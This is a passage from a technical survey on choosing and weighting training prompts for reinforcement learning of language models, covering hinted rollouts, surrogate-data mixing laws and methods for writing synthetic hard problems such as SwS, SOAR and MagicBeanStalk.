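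Qu, Setlur and colleagues suggest that training on guided problems helps with the original, unguided ones because models often restate and reconsider the partial solution they are given, and so practise continuing from ideas they could plausibly reach without help. To test this, the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer to the partial solution. It solved more guided problems but did worse on the unguided ones.

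*Teach to Learn* (2026) gives evidence that transfer from hinted to unhinted problems can be weak. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the gradients from solving problems with and without hints were often nearly at right angles, so a small update for one would do little for the other. Using several hints per failed problem produced faster gains at first, but accuracy on the original problems later declined. With one hint, accuracy improved more slowly but kept rising.

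The method in that paper therefore reduces the influence of hinted rollouts as the model improves. Their weight depends on

**all-wrong groups / (all-wrong groups + mixed groups)**

counting only groups without hints. If 60% of groups are all wrong and 20% are mixed, the ratio is 0.75. If those shares reverse, it falls to 0.25. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, instead remove hints one at a time, starting with the least important, until only the original prompt remains.

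*Beacon* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which the model writes a response with a hint, but training computes the update as if the response answered the original prompt. This avoids rewarding the model for using the hint. However, the response may be very unlikely without the hint, which could bring back some of the instability of training on solutions the model didn't write.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because transfer can happen slowly and the methods supply different kinds of help. A developer can check for transfer by measuring the pass rate on the original prompts throughout training. A rising score on guided prompts may only mean that the model is getting better at using guidance.

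### When to drop a prompt

Some prompts look unsolved because of a fault in the prompt, the reference answer or the checker. The failed responses are worth inspecting first, because they may contain correct answers in the wrong format or stop at the length limit. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a comparison of training methods for a small vision-language model, describes a measurement error that would have selected formatting failures instead of hard problems. With that error avoided, supplying half of the solution raised the success rate from 7.2% to 34.4%, which suggests that many of the problems were sound and within the model's reach.

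Missing information is another common fault. Chen, Prasad and colleagues started with 8,922 problems with no success in 64 attempts. Some were incomplete or referred to figures that weren't there, and others had wrong reference answers. GPT-5.4 judged about a third to be incomplete or unanswerable. A stricter filter kept only the 958 problems on which GPT-5.4's majority answer over three attempts matched the reference. This filter also removes valid problems that GPT-5.4 gets wrong, so the 89% it removed weren't necessarily all faulty. The Llama model scored 32.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark after training on those 958 problems and 24.2% after training on all 8,922. The Qwen model's score hardly changed.

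If a strong model repeatedly reaches the same answer and it differs from the reference, the developer should check the reference. If the trained model fails even with most of a correct solution in the prompt, either the checker is faulty or the model lacks some necessary knowledge. Qu, Setlur and colleagues expect that guidance alone won't be enough when knowledge is missing. The developer can set such a prompt aside, teach the missing skill with newly written practice problems, and test the prompt again later.

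Faulty prompts should be removed from both the training set and the test set, but valid prompts that the model never solves should stay in the test set. In the running example, removing the unsolved prompts from the test set would cut the measured target risk from 13.6% to 1.8% without changing the model.

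## Mixing target prompts with surrogate prompts

Weighting can increase the influence of the 500 hard prompts in the running example, but it can't add new ones. A developer who can't collect enough hard prompts from users can supplement them with *surrogate prompts*, which come from a more accessible source such as a public dataset, another product's logs or a model that writes new problems. Surrogate prompts may differ from the target prompts in ways the developer doesn't know about.

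### Why matching the shares is not enough

Suppose 60% of the prompts in a surrogate source are hard. Adding 3,750 of them to the running example restores the target's split of 80% easy and 20% hard:

| | Original prompts | Surrogate prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,500 | 1,500 | 11,000 (80%) |
| Hard | 500 | 2,250 | 2,750 (20%) |

But 82% of the hard prompts now come from the surrogate source. Suppose the hard target prompts are half geometry and half number theory, and the hard surrogate prompts are all number theory. Hard geometry makes up 10% of the target, but the addition reduced its share of the training set from 2.5% to 1.8%. The mismatch for geometry has therefore grown, even though the total share of hard prompts now matches the target. Density-ratio weights could correct this only by putting more weight on the same 250 geometry prompts.

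The surrogate prompts may also call for different responses than the target prompts. If users want a full derivation but the surrogate prompts come from a competition that accepts a final answer alone, fine-tuning on the competition's answers will teach the model to leave out the derivation.

### How much weight to give surrogate data

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, analyse a simple way to control the influence of surrogate data. With n target examples and m surrogate examples, the developer minimizes

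**(1 − α) × average loss on target examples + α × average loss on surrogate examples**

plus an optional penalty on large parameters. The weight α runs from 0 (target data only) to 1 (surrogate data only). Pooling the two sets without weights is the same as choosing α = m/(n + m), so the larger source dominates simply because it is larger.

Their simplest case is estimating an average. Each target example is a list of d numbers, equal to an unknown true list plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Surrogate examples are noisy copies of a different list, at a squared distance Δ² from the first. The weighted estimate is (1 − α) times the target average plus α times the surrogate average, and its expected squared error is

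**α²Δ² + α²d/m + (1 − α)²d/n**

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from moving the estimate towards the wrong list. The other two are variance, from the noise in each average. More surrogate examples shrink the middle term but leave the bias unchanged. The best weight is

**α = (d/n) / (Δ² + d/m + d/n)**

Here are the errors for d = 100, with 1,000 target examples and 10,000 surrogate examples:

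| Squared distance Δ² | Target only | Surrogate only | Pooled | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.0375 (α = 0.625) |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.510 | 0.42 | 0.084 (α = 0.164) |

Pooling sets α to 0.91 in both rows, which halves the error when the sources are close and more than quadruples it when they are far apart. In this model, pooling beats target data alone only if Δ² is less than d/n + d/m, which is 0.11 here.

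Rearranging the formula for the lowest error shows that, with the best weight, m surrogate examples are equivalent to d/(Δ² + d/m) additional target examples. The 10,000 surrogates are equivalent to 1,667 target examples at a squared distance of 0.05, and 196 at a distance of 0.5. Even an unlimited supply would be equivalent to only 2,000 and 200. Once a developer has a few thousand surrogates from a distant source, finding a closer source will help far more than collecting more examples from the distant one.

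The weight α doesn't have to be exact. At a squared distance of 0.05, any α between 0.5 and 0.75 gives an error of at most 0.040, compared with the minimum of 0.0375. At a distance of 0.5, any α below 0.33 gives a lower error than target data alone.

#### Stein's paradox

According to these formulas, the best weight always reduces the error, however unrelated the surrogate data is. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, a classical result in statistics. When three or more averages are estimated at once, moving the sample averages towards an arbitrary point by a carefully chosen amount gives a lower total expected error than using them unchanged.

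The best amount depends on Δ², which the developer doesn't know. But the developer can estimate the denominator in the formula for α, Δ² + d/m + d/n, from the data, because it is the expected squared distance between the two sample averages. If the sample averages are far apart, α should be small. The noise in this distance largely averages out with 100 coordinates, but with only one or two, the distance is too noisy for the method to guarantee an improvement.

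The guarantee covers only the total error, so individual coordinates can get worse. Similarly, surrogate data could improve a language model's average performance on the target prompts while worsening its performance on a small group of them.

#### What the distance means for prompts

In the averaging example, Δ² measures how far apart the best parameters for the two sources are, not directly how different the examples look. Under pure covariate shift, a flexible enough model has one set of parameters that is right for both sources, so the distance is zero and pooling is the best choice. The distance is positive if the model can't be right on both sources, or if the sources have different standards for a good response. A developer can't determine this distance by inspecting the prompts, so they have to train on the surrogate data to measure its effect.

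### Predicting the effect of a mixture

Training a model for every combination of n, m and α would be expensive, so Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law that predicts the results from a smaller number of runs. Let T(n) be the excess error after training on n target examples alone, and S(m) the excess error *on the target* after training on m surrogate examples alone. "Excess" means above the lowest error that any model could reach. The law is

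**excess error ≈ α² S(∞) + [α² (S(m) − S(∞))^(1/β) + (1 − α)² T(n)^(1/β)]^β**

The exponent β describes how quickly errors fall with more data. When β = 1, the law has the same form as the error in the averaging example, with S(∞) in place of Δ². Fitting it takes four steps:

1. Train on target sets of several sizes and fit the test error with a curve of the form A + B/n^β. The constant A estimates the lowest possible error.
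2. Train on surrogate sets of several sizes, test on target data, and fit a second curve of the same form. The difference between its constant and A estimates S(∞).
3. Insert the estimates into the law, using β from the first curve, and find the α with the lowest predicted error.
4. Train on the mixture with that weight.

For example, suppose β = 0.5 and the lowest possible failure rate is 10%. Training on the available target data alone gives a failure rate of 20%. Training on the surrogate data alone gives 18%, which would fall to 15% with unlimited surrogates. Subtracting the lowest possible rate gives T(n) = 0.10, S(m) = 0.08 and S(∞) = 0.05. The law predicts that the failure rate is lowest, at 16.1%, when α is about 0.68. If there are ten times as many surrogate examples as target ones, pooling would give 17.0%.

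Jain and colleagues proved results consistent with the law for several simple statistical models, including linear regression, and tested it on real data. They trained small classifiers to recognize positive film reviews from IMDB, using reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads as surrogates. They also trained an image classifier with surrogates that shared no images or categories with the target set. The law predicted the effect of α well for most combinations. Well-chosen weights gave a lower error than either source alone, but with pooling, adding surrogates sometimes raised the error.

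The law assumes that errors fall at the same rate with target and surrogate data. Jain and colleagues often measured somewhat different exponents for the two. Using the target's exponent worked reasonably well, but they expect the law to fail if the difference is large. None of their experiments used a language model to generate text.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) studies the same weighted objective but reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict the previous result. It finds that when the surrogate data is poor, the best weight approaches zero and any fixed positive weight leaves an error that never disappears. The averaging formula shows how both results can hold. At a squared distance of 0.05, increasing the target examples from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the best surrogate weight α from 0.625 to 0.016, and the surrogates then reduce the error by under 2%. Keeping the weight at 0.625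 would make the error about 24 times as large as with target data alone. Surrogate data helps most when target data is scarce, and its weight has to fall as target data accumulates.

In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) also find that the error falls and then rises as the proportion of synthetic data increases. They confirmed this pattern with image classifiers and with models that find lesions in brain scans. In their regression model, the number of synthetic examples that minimizes a bound on the error grows roughly as the number of real examples to the power of 0.75 to 0.78. Doubling the real data therefore raises that number by only about 70%.

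### Which prompts to add

If the surrogate prompts are as good as target prompts and the developer can choose how many of them are hard, matching the target's mix of hard and easy prompts is usually not the best choice.

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. The subjects are equally difficult, and the error in each falls as 1/n after n hours of study. With 100 hours, a student who divides the time 90/10 has an expected error of 0.9/90 + 0.1/10 = 2.0%. Dividing it 75/25 gives 0.9/75 + 0.1/25 = 1.6%, a reduction of one fifth. The tenth hour of Chinese history reduces the expected error more than the ninetieth hour of European history does, even though the exam has fewer questions on Chinese history.

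The best division is proportional to the square root of each subject's share. Since √0.9 is three times √0.1, the larger subject gets three times as much as the smaller one. If errors fall more slowly, as n^(−a) with a below 1, the best division is proportional to the share raised to the power 1/(1 + a), which is closer to the exam's own mix, and the benefit is smaller. With a = 0.5, the best division is 81/19, and it lowers the error only to 12.29%, from 12.65% under the exam's own mix. These calculations assume that studying one subject doesn't affect the other.

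A developer also has to account for the prompts already in the training set. Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, a method for selecting synthetic training examples, minimize the sum over regions of

**importance / (existing examples + new examples)**

The solution is to add examples to each region until its total is proportional to the square root of its importance. A region that already has more than this gets no new examples.

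In the running example, assume that each region's contribution to the target risk falls as 1/n. Its importance is then its current contribution times its current number of prompts, which is 0.016 × 9,500 = 152 for easy prompts and 0.12 × 500 = 60 for hard ones. The best ratio of hard to easy prompts is √(60/152) = 0.63. The set already has 9,500 easy prompts, so it would need about 5,970 hard ones to reach this ratio, which is 5,470 more than it has. All 3,750 new prompts should therefore be hard. Adding easy prompts as well would make sense only after about 5,470 hard ones had been added.

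The next table compares three ways to choose the 3,750 prompts. The last column uses a much slower learning curve, with an exponent of 0.28 from one of Medvedev and colleagues' examples.

| New prompts | Hard share of the new training set | Target risk if failures fall as 1/n | Target risk if failures fall as 1/n^0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% hard | 9% | 6.0% | 10.8% |
| 60% hard | 20% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
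| All hard | 31% | 3.0% | 8.2% |

The starting risk is 13.6%. The 1/n column is very optimistic, since its last row implies that the failure rate on hard prompts would fall from 60% to 7%. But the options rank in the same order in both columns, and adding only hard prompts reduces the risk more than restoring the target's 80/20 split. All the figures assume that a surrogate prompt is as useful as a target prompt. If the surrogates come from a distant source, the gains level off much earlier, as in the averaging example.

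LiBaGS is a method for classifiers. It scores an example's importance by how close it lies to the boundary between two classes, how uncertain the classifier is about it, and how realistic it looks. It stops adding examples when the gain from the next one becomes small. Randomly chosen examples also produced part of the reported gains. On an artificial task with two curved classes, accuracy was 88.6% without synthetic examples, 94.5% with LiBaGS, and 93.0% with the same number of randomly chosen examples. For telling handwritten 3s from 8s, accuracy was 93.9% without synthetic examples, 95.4% with LiBaGS, and 94.9% with randomly chosen examples.

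*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) applies a related idea to a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The model writes its own practice examples for each test question, and writes more of them when it is less confident in its answer. Fine-tuning on these examples and then including them in the prompt raised scores on 17 benchmarks by a relative average of 7.2%. That result is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much writing more examples for low-confidence questions contributed.

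### What the surrogate prompts have to cover

Surrogate prompts can differ from target prompts in their average properties or in how those properties vary. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues, 2025) studies both differences in linear regression, where each example is a list of features. It assumes that the true relation between features and outcome is the same in both sources. If a model trains on enough target data together with the synthetic data, a difference in how the features vary together (a covariance shift) affects the target error, but a difference in their averages (a mean shift) does not, in the limit of large datasets with many features. In some settings, synthetic data works best when its covariance matches the target's.

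For prompts, a mean shift might be a surrogate set in which every problem is worded more formally. A covariance shift might be a set whose problems differ in numbers and names but all need the same method. The target prompts can correct for a mean shift because it involves only one direction among many, but they can't as easily make up for variety that the surrogates lack. When Rezaei and colleagues considered training on synthetic data alone, the mean shift increased the error, so it is worth keeping some target prompts in the mixture.

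The theory treats each class separately and covers only linear models. Rezaei and colleagues also used covariance matching to select generated images for training deep networks, and it did as well as or better than several other selection methods. Whether it works for prompts is an open question.

Training prompts that exactly match the target prompts aren't always best. In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study regression problems in which some features vary a lot in the target data and others hardly vary, which makes their effects hard to learn. They find that adding a second, surrogate source makes the error fall at a faster *rate* as the datasets grow when the features that hardly vary in the target data vary much more in the surrogate data, and when the surrogate set is neither too small nor too large relative to the target set. The model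 can then learn the effects of the high-variation features from the target data and the effects of the others from the surrogate data.

In one of the paper's examples, the surrogate set grows more slowly than the target set. If it grows as n^0.8, where n is the number of target prompts, the formulas imply that ten times as much target data, with the matching increase in surrogates, divides the error by about 5.9 using the target data alone, 6.3 using the surrogates alone and 7.9 using both. For a developer with few hard prompts, this suggests looking for a source rich in what the target set lacks, even if it resembles the average target prompt less closely.

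Model-written data tends to have the opposite fault of under-representing rare cases. Text generation usually excludes unlikely words or makes them less probable, and any finite sample will miss some rare cases. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when synthetic data contains only the k most common items of knowledge. It assumes that the item of rank i appears in real data with probability proportional to i^(−b), where b is above 1. Seeing the item of rank k then takes on the order of k^b examples. Rarer items appear only in the real data, so if real data makes up a share π of the mixture, learning them takes on the order of k^b/π examples in total.

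For instance, if k = 100, b = 1.5 and 10% of the data is real, these thresholds are about 1,000 and 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. The error hardly improves between them. A developer might then conclude that more data no longer helps, when more *real* data would help. Wang, Qi and colleagues observed the three phases in an image classification task with many rare categories.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk prove in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost always wrong on real data that the synthetic data doesn't cover. This can happen even when the synthetic and real distributions are arbitrarily close by a standard measure of distance. They built such a classifier for photographs and generated images. Its error was up to 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25%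 on the photographs.

Odunlami and colleagues built this worst case deliberately. Among classifiers trained in the ordinary way, those with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones. They also show that a guarantee is still possible if the classifier's output can't change abruptly between similar inputs and most real examples lie close to synthetic ones. But a developer can rarely verify these conditions for a language model, so the final test has to use real target prompts.

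### Evidence from language models

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) supports the general picture with evidence from pretraining. It covers more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small target corpus, such as text in a less common language, with plentiful generic text. It reports that developers could repeat the target text 15 to 20 times, much more than when training on it alone, because the generic text limited overfitting. The best number of repetitions depended on the amount of target data, the model size and the computing budget.

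One way to set α is to repeat the target examples. In the averaging example, the best weights make each target example count 6 times as much as a surrogate when the squared distance is 0.05, and 51 times as much when it is 0.5. If the pretraining result applied, repeating the target data could achieve the first ratio, but repeating it enough to achieve the second would risk overfitting, so using fewer surrogates would be safer.

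Wu and colleagues trained an 81.5-million-parameter language model with text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange as the target and text from six other sources as the surrogate. When the surrogate set grew somewhat faster than the target set, as n^1.25, the model trained on the mixture improved at a faster rate than models trained on either source alone. The rate did not noticeably improve when the surrogate set grew as n^0.75 or n^1.75. These results fit the prediction that mixing improves the rate only within a certain range of relative sizes, but they don't match the predicted range, since the regression theory requires the surrogate set to grow more slowly than the target set.

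Reinforcement learning experiments have tested mixtures of prompts more directly. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, with and without 20,000 synthetic ones. Adding the synthetic problems improved results on both programming and mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic problems matched the programming scores of one trained on real problems. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that training on synthetic mathematics problems, developed from hard ones, raised gpt-oss-120b's average benchmark score from 61.2 to 69.8.

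Mixing different domains also seems to do little harm. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage with 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output, and reports that combining them caused no loss on any of its benchmarks, though the stage lasted only about 70 steps. In *Olmo 3* (2025), mixing domains lowered the reward in each domain during training but not the scores on later tests, so training reward would have been a misleading way to choose a mixture. Training only on prompts with precise formatting instructions gave about the same score on that skill as training on the mixture, but it made general responses worse. The surrogate data seems to have limited overfitting, much as it does in the theory.

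### How far the theory carries over to reinforcement learning

None of these experiments fitted Jain and colleagues' scaling law to reinforcement learning, where it would probably need changes for several reasons.

Surrogate prompts may cause less bias in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on surrogate examples copies the style and mistakes of their responses, whereas a reliable checker rewards only correct responses. A surrogate prompt can still do harm if its checker applies a different standard from the target's, or if learning to solve it makes the model worse at target prompts. Strong results from training on purely synthetic programming problems are consistent with a small bias, but programs can check answers unusually well in that field.

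The checker also matters when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) analyses training each new model on equal amounts of fresh real data and data generated by the previous model. The best weight on the real data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) proves the same result for a type of linear regression that fits its training data exactly, and finds that the weight on real data should be at least one half in every setting it covers. The synthetic data there are unchecked responses from the previous model, so the result is relevant to fine-tuning on a model's own unfiltered responses, but it doesn't set a minimum share of real prompts for training with verifiable rewards.

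Variance also works differently in reinforcement learning. Each data point in the averaging example provides one noisy observation, whereas a developer can reduce the noise by sampling more rollouts for the same prompt. The extra rollouts don't increase the variety of problems.

Finally, α no longer controls the surrogates' influence by itself, because the objective also weights prompts by pass rate. Suppose the developer draws surrogate prompts 62.5% of the time, and the model solves 5% of its attempts at surrogate prompts and 40% at target prompts. Under expected reward, a surrogate prompt has a gradient mass of 0.0475 and a target prompt 0.24, so the surrogates supply only about 25% of the total. Under GRPO with many rollouts, they supply about 43%. These shares shift as the pass rates change during training.

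A developer can therefore use the theory to choose a few mixtures to try, but has to compare them by experiment. In the simple models, the error changes slowly around the best weight, so three or four values of α may be enough. The comparison needs held-out target prompts, with a separate pass rate for each important kind of hard prompt. In the geometry example, a single pass rate for all hard prompts could rise even if the model improved only in number theory.

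## Writing synthetic prompts for the gap

If no existing source has enough problems like the ones the model fails, a developer can have a language model write them. In the earlier geometry example, this would mean writing new hard geometry problems instead of adding more number theory. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside some target prompts for testing, and use others to find the regions where the model fails most.
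2. Have a model write new prompts for those regions, often starting from the failed prompts.
3. Get a reference answer for each new prompt, either by running code or by asking a strong model several times and discarding prompts on which its answers disagree.
4. Estimate the pass rate of the model in training on each new prompt, and discard those it always or never solves.
5. Mix the remaining prompts with the original training set and continue training.
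6. Test the model again on the target prompts from step 1.

The best mixing weight depends on the same trade-off as it does for any other surrogate source. The third and fourth steps are the hardest because the problems most worth adding have answers that are the hardest to check.

### SwS: from failed problems to new ones

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, applied this approach to mathematics. They first trained each model with GRPO for 200 steps and recorded its accuracy on every problem, because an untrained base model also fails many problems that it learns quickly once training starts. A problem counted as a weakness if the model's accuracy on it stayed below 50% in every pass through the data and trended downwards. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 915 of about 12,000 problems met both conditions. They meant the rule to cover problems that the model consistently fails, but as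 written it leaves out problems that the model never solves, because accuracy that stays at zero has no downward trend.

A 70-billion-parameter model then listed the concepts behind each failed problem, such as "distance and midpoint formulas in 3D space", and wrote new problems that combined concepts from the same branch of mathematics. Each branch's share of the new problems was proportional to its failure rate. This rule ignores how common the branch is in the target. Suppose geometry has a failure rate of 60% and makes up 1% of the target, while algebra has a failure rate of 30% and makes up 30%. Geometry would get twice as many new problems as algebra, although algebra contributes 15 times as much to the target risk.

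There were about a million first drafts. Two language models rated their quality, and this filter rejected 78% of the problems that reached it. A reasoning model answered each remaining problem several times, and Liang and colleagues kept the problem if at least half of the answers agreed. Finally, they kept only problems that the model being trained solved 25% to 75% of the time. They added 40,000 of these to the original set and trained for another 600 steps. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model for the same number of steps on only the original problems.

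| Model size | Original problems only | With synthetic problems | Gain in points | Gain with AIME averaged over 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 40.4% | 42.9% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 7B | 46.7% | 56.7% | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 32B | 60.7% | 68.4% | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The scores are averages over eight benchmarks. Two of these are AIME competitions with only 30 problems each, and the main results count a single attempt at each problem. On AIME 2025, the 32B model's score rose from 6.7% to 40.0% on a single attempt, but only from 24.6% to 31.8% when averaged over 32 attempts. The last column shows the average gain recalculated with the more reliable 32-attempt AIME scores. All three models still improve, but the 32B model's gain is a little over half as large.

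This comparison doesn't separate the effect of targeting weaknesses from the effect of having 40,000 more problems. Liang and colleagues separated the two in another experiment, where they took 40,000 existing problems from a large public collection, choosing either those most similar to the 7B model's failures or a random selection. The similar problems led to higher accuracy, while the model soon solved most of the random ones every time. A developer with a large enough collection may therefore get some of the benefit without writing new problems.

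### What the difficulty filter removes

SwS keeps only problems with pass rates between 25% and 75%, the same range that Bae and colleagues use, so it also removes the hardest ones. With eight attempts per problem, a problem with a true pass rate of 5% gets through the filter only 6% of the time. The new problems therefore share concepts with the failed ones but are much easier, and they can help with the failed ones only if the skill transfers.

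Liang and colleagues also compared synthetic problems of different difficulty over 200 training steps. Problems with five to seven successes in eight attempts gave the fastest early gains, but those gains then stopped. Problems with one to four successes gave slower gains that lasted longest. This suggests the lower limit of 25% may be too strict when training runs long enough.

The filter has a second purpose, which is to catch wrong reference answers. Liang and colleagues tested this on 500 human-written problems with known answers, using a weaker model as the source of the labels:

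| Problems kept | Number | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| All, with one answer each | 500 | 80.6% |
| All, with the most common of several answers | 500 | 85.4% |
| Those where over half of the answers agree | 444 | 94.4% |
| Those where the student also gives that answer at least 25% of the time | 407 | 97.5% |

The last step removed 37 problems. The percentages imply that about 15 of these had wrong labels and about 22 had correct ones. So on problems where the student rarely matched the reference answer, about 40% of the labels were wrong, compared with 2.5% on the rest. A developer can't tell from pass rates alone which of those 37 problems are difficult and which are mislabelled.

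Some of the synthetic problems have no correct answer. In one, D is the midpoint of BC, but BD is also 3 longer than DC. The labelling model still gave an answer, 15/2, and the student never matched it. To keep harder problems without keeping flawed ones like this, a developer needs a check that doesn't rely on the student, such as a second strong model, a program that computes the answer or a proof checker.

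### Rewarding a teacher for the student's progress

A model can also learn which problems to write. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, introduce a method called SOAR for problems the model can't yet solve. They started with mathematics problems that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all of 128 attempts, and used two copies of that model as teacher and student. The teacher never sees the hard problems. In each round, it writes several sets of 64 questions with answers, and a student trains on each set for 10 steps. The teacher's reward for a set is

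**student's accuracy on real hard problems after training − accuracy before**

The student then returns to its earlier state. If the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, the best trained student becomes the new starting point, so later questions have to help a stronger student.

Sundaram and colleagues tested the questions from successful rounds by adding them to the hard training problems and training a fresh student. Training on the hard problems alone gave a pass@32 of 9.6% on held-out hard problems from the MATH dataset, and adding the questions raised it by 9.3 points. The gain on HARP, a second dataset, was 4.2 points. Using four times as many rollouts per hard problem, without synthetic questions, added only 2.8 points on MATH. The questions also helped on a third dataset that was not used to train the teacher.

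Single-attempt accuracy on the hard MATH problems rose about fourfold, but only from 0.5% to about 2%. Adding the 6,750 standard MATH training problems, which people wrote, helped more. The synthetic questions gave 75% of that gain on the hard MATH problems and 50% on HARP. SOAR is therefore most useful when a developer has hard problems but no easier ones.

Training a student to evaluate each set takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports that a reimplementation of SOAR needed 16 short training runs per round and took 109 GPU-hours for 20 rounds. *CompassPlay* instead estimates a new problem's value from the cosine similarity between two gradients, one from a verified solution to that problem and the other from solutions to a small reference set that represents the target. This similarity is the problem's reward, and it is high when a small update on the new problem would also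 help with the reference problems. A full 200-step run of this method took 95 GPU-hours.

This reward distinguishes between equally difficult problems that teach different skills. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, a model that trained only on generated coding tasks scored 2.7 points higher on mathematics and 1.5 points higher on coding than one whose task generator was rewarded for difficulty alone. The mathematics gain is uncertain because the average varied by almost 3 points between runs. Rewarding difficulty alone gave about the same mathematics score as not training the generator (47.7% versus 48.0%).

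### Breaking hard problems into subproblems

*MagicBeanStalk* describes a way to turn a hard problem into new ones that need the same chain of reasoning:

1. Strong models solve the hard problem, and a checker confirms the answer.
2. A strong model splits the problem into up to three easier subproblems, and then splits those in the same way. It keeps a split only if worked solutions to the subproblems help some weaker model solve the larger problem.
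3. The strong model writes harder versions of the smallest subproblems and combines them, level by level, into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
4. The developer keeps new problems on which the model in training has both successes and failures in eight attempts, with at least one correct response that finishes within the length limit.

The obvious alternative is to show a strong model the hard problem and its solution and ask for variants. *MagicBeanStalk* compares the two methods on about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all of eight attempts, and reports the results of training on each kind of data:

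| | No extra training | Direct variants | Subproblem method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems that led to at least one usable new problem | – | 43.8% | 74.7% |
| Original hard problems solved in at least one of eight new attempts | 9.5% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
| Average score on eight benchmarks | 61.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% |

The subproblem method produced many more usable problems, but it was only slightly better on the original hard ones. Training on only existing problems of suitable difficulty from the source collection also achieved much of the benchmark gain, raising the average to 67.0%.

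The length limit explains much of the gain too. Training and the main tests both limited responses to about 16,000 tokens. Doubling the limit in testing raised the untrained model's average to 75.9% and shrank the subproblem method's advantage from about 8 points to 1.5. Much of what the model learned was probably to finish sooner. On 47 much harder competition problems, however, the advantage was still about 11 points at the longer limit, which is better evidence of new ability.

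### Chains of easier variants

If easier problems help because they lead up to a hard one, a set of linked problems should help more than a set of unrelated problems of equal difficulty. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*. They started from hard programming problems and had a model write a medium and an easy version of each. In one set, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings, the medium problem is to find the smallest sector that contains every bearing in a list, and the hard problem is to find such a sector at every point on a map.

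This produced 1,012 chains, or 3,036 problems. The comparison set had the same number of problems at each level and the same spread of pass rates, but its problems were not versions of one another. Sancaktar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set with three schedules: an abrupt move from easy to medium to hard, a gradual move, and an even mixture throughout.

Linked chains raised the model's success rate on the medium and hard training problems with both the abrupt and gradual schedules. But the differences on separate benchmarks were marginal, with a small gain for linked chains under the abrupt schedule and inconsistent results under the others. The unlinked problems were more varied because they came from independent starting points, which may have offset some of the benefit of linking.

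Difficulty seemed to matter more. Training on 3,036 medium problems gave the best balance of speed and benchmark performance, while easy problems led to overfitting and hard ones slowed learning. The difficulty labels came from the pass rates of gpt-oss-120b with little reasoning, rather than those of the model being trained. Dividing 20,000 problems among four kinds of coding task also gave better results on mathematics than using 20,000 of one kind, and it avoided overfitting to easy problems.

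### Self-play and the drift towards what the model can do

In self-play, one model or one copy of a model writes prompts while another learns to answer them, and the prompts change as training continues. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, use this approach for general requests in a method called eva. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and a reward model scores them. In its main version for DPO, eva measures how informative a prompt is by

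**highest reward − lowest reward**

Eva samples prompts in proportion to this gap and rewrites them into new, usually more complex ones. Starting from 10,000 prompts, it raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 51.6% after ordinary DPO to 60.1%. A second round with 10,000 new human prompts gave 59.8%. Rewriting prompts chosen at random gave 57.5%, and using the informative prompts without rewriting them gave about 56%, so both the sampling and the rewriting contributed. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, eva added only 0.3 points.

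The gap is a substitute for the difference between the model's responses and the best possible one, which a developer can't observe. It fails on prompts where every response is equally bad. If a good response would score 0.9 but all of the model's responses score 0.2, the measured gap is zero, and eva will not choose that prompt. Rewards for difficulty have the same problem when they require at least one success. These methods therefore favour prompts that the model can already answer well some of the time, even if most of the target risk comes from prompts it always fails.

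The mix of topics in the generated prompts can also drift away from the target. Over successive rounds, eva wrote a growing share of mathematics and coding prompts. This may suit a benchmark with many such prompts, but it would widen the mismatch for a company whose customers mostly want help with letters. Ye and colleagues designed eva for cases where the target distribution is unknown. If it is known, the developer can fix the share of each region and let the generator choose prompts only within regions.

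*PromptCoT 2.0* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the prompt writer using existing problems and the concepts they involve. One model writes eight possible plans for getting from the concepts to a given problem, and training favours the plan to which a second model assigns the highest probability together with the problem. The second model then learns to write both the plan and the problem from the concepts alone. Training alternates between the two models.

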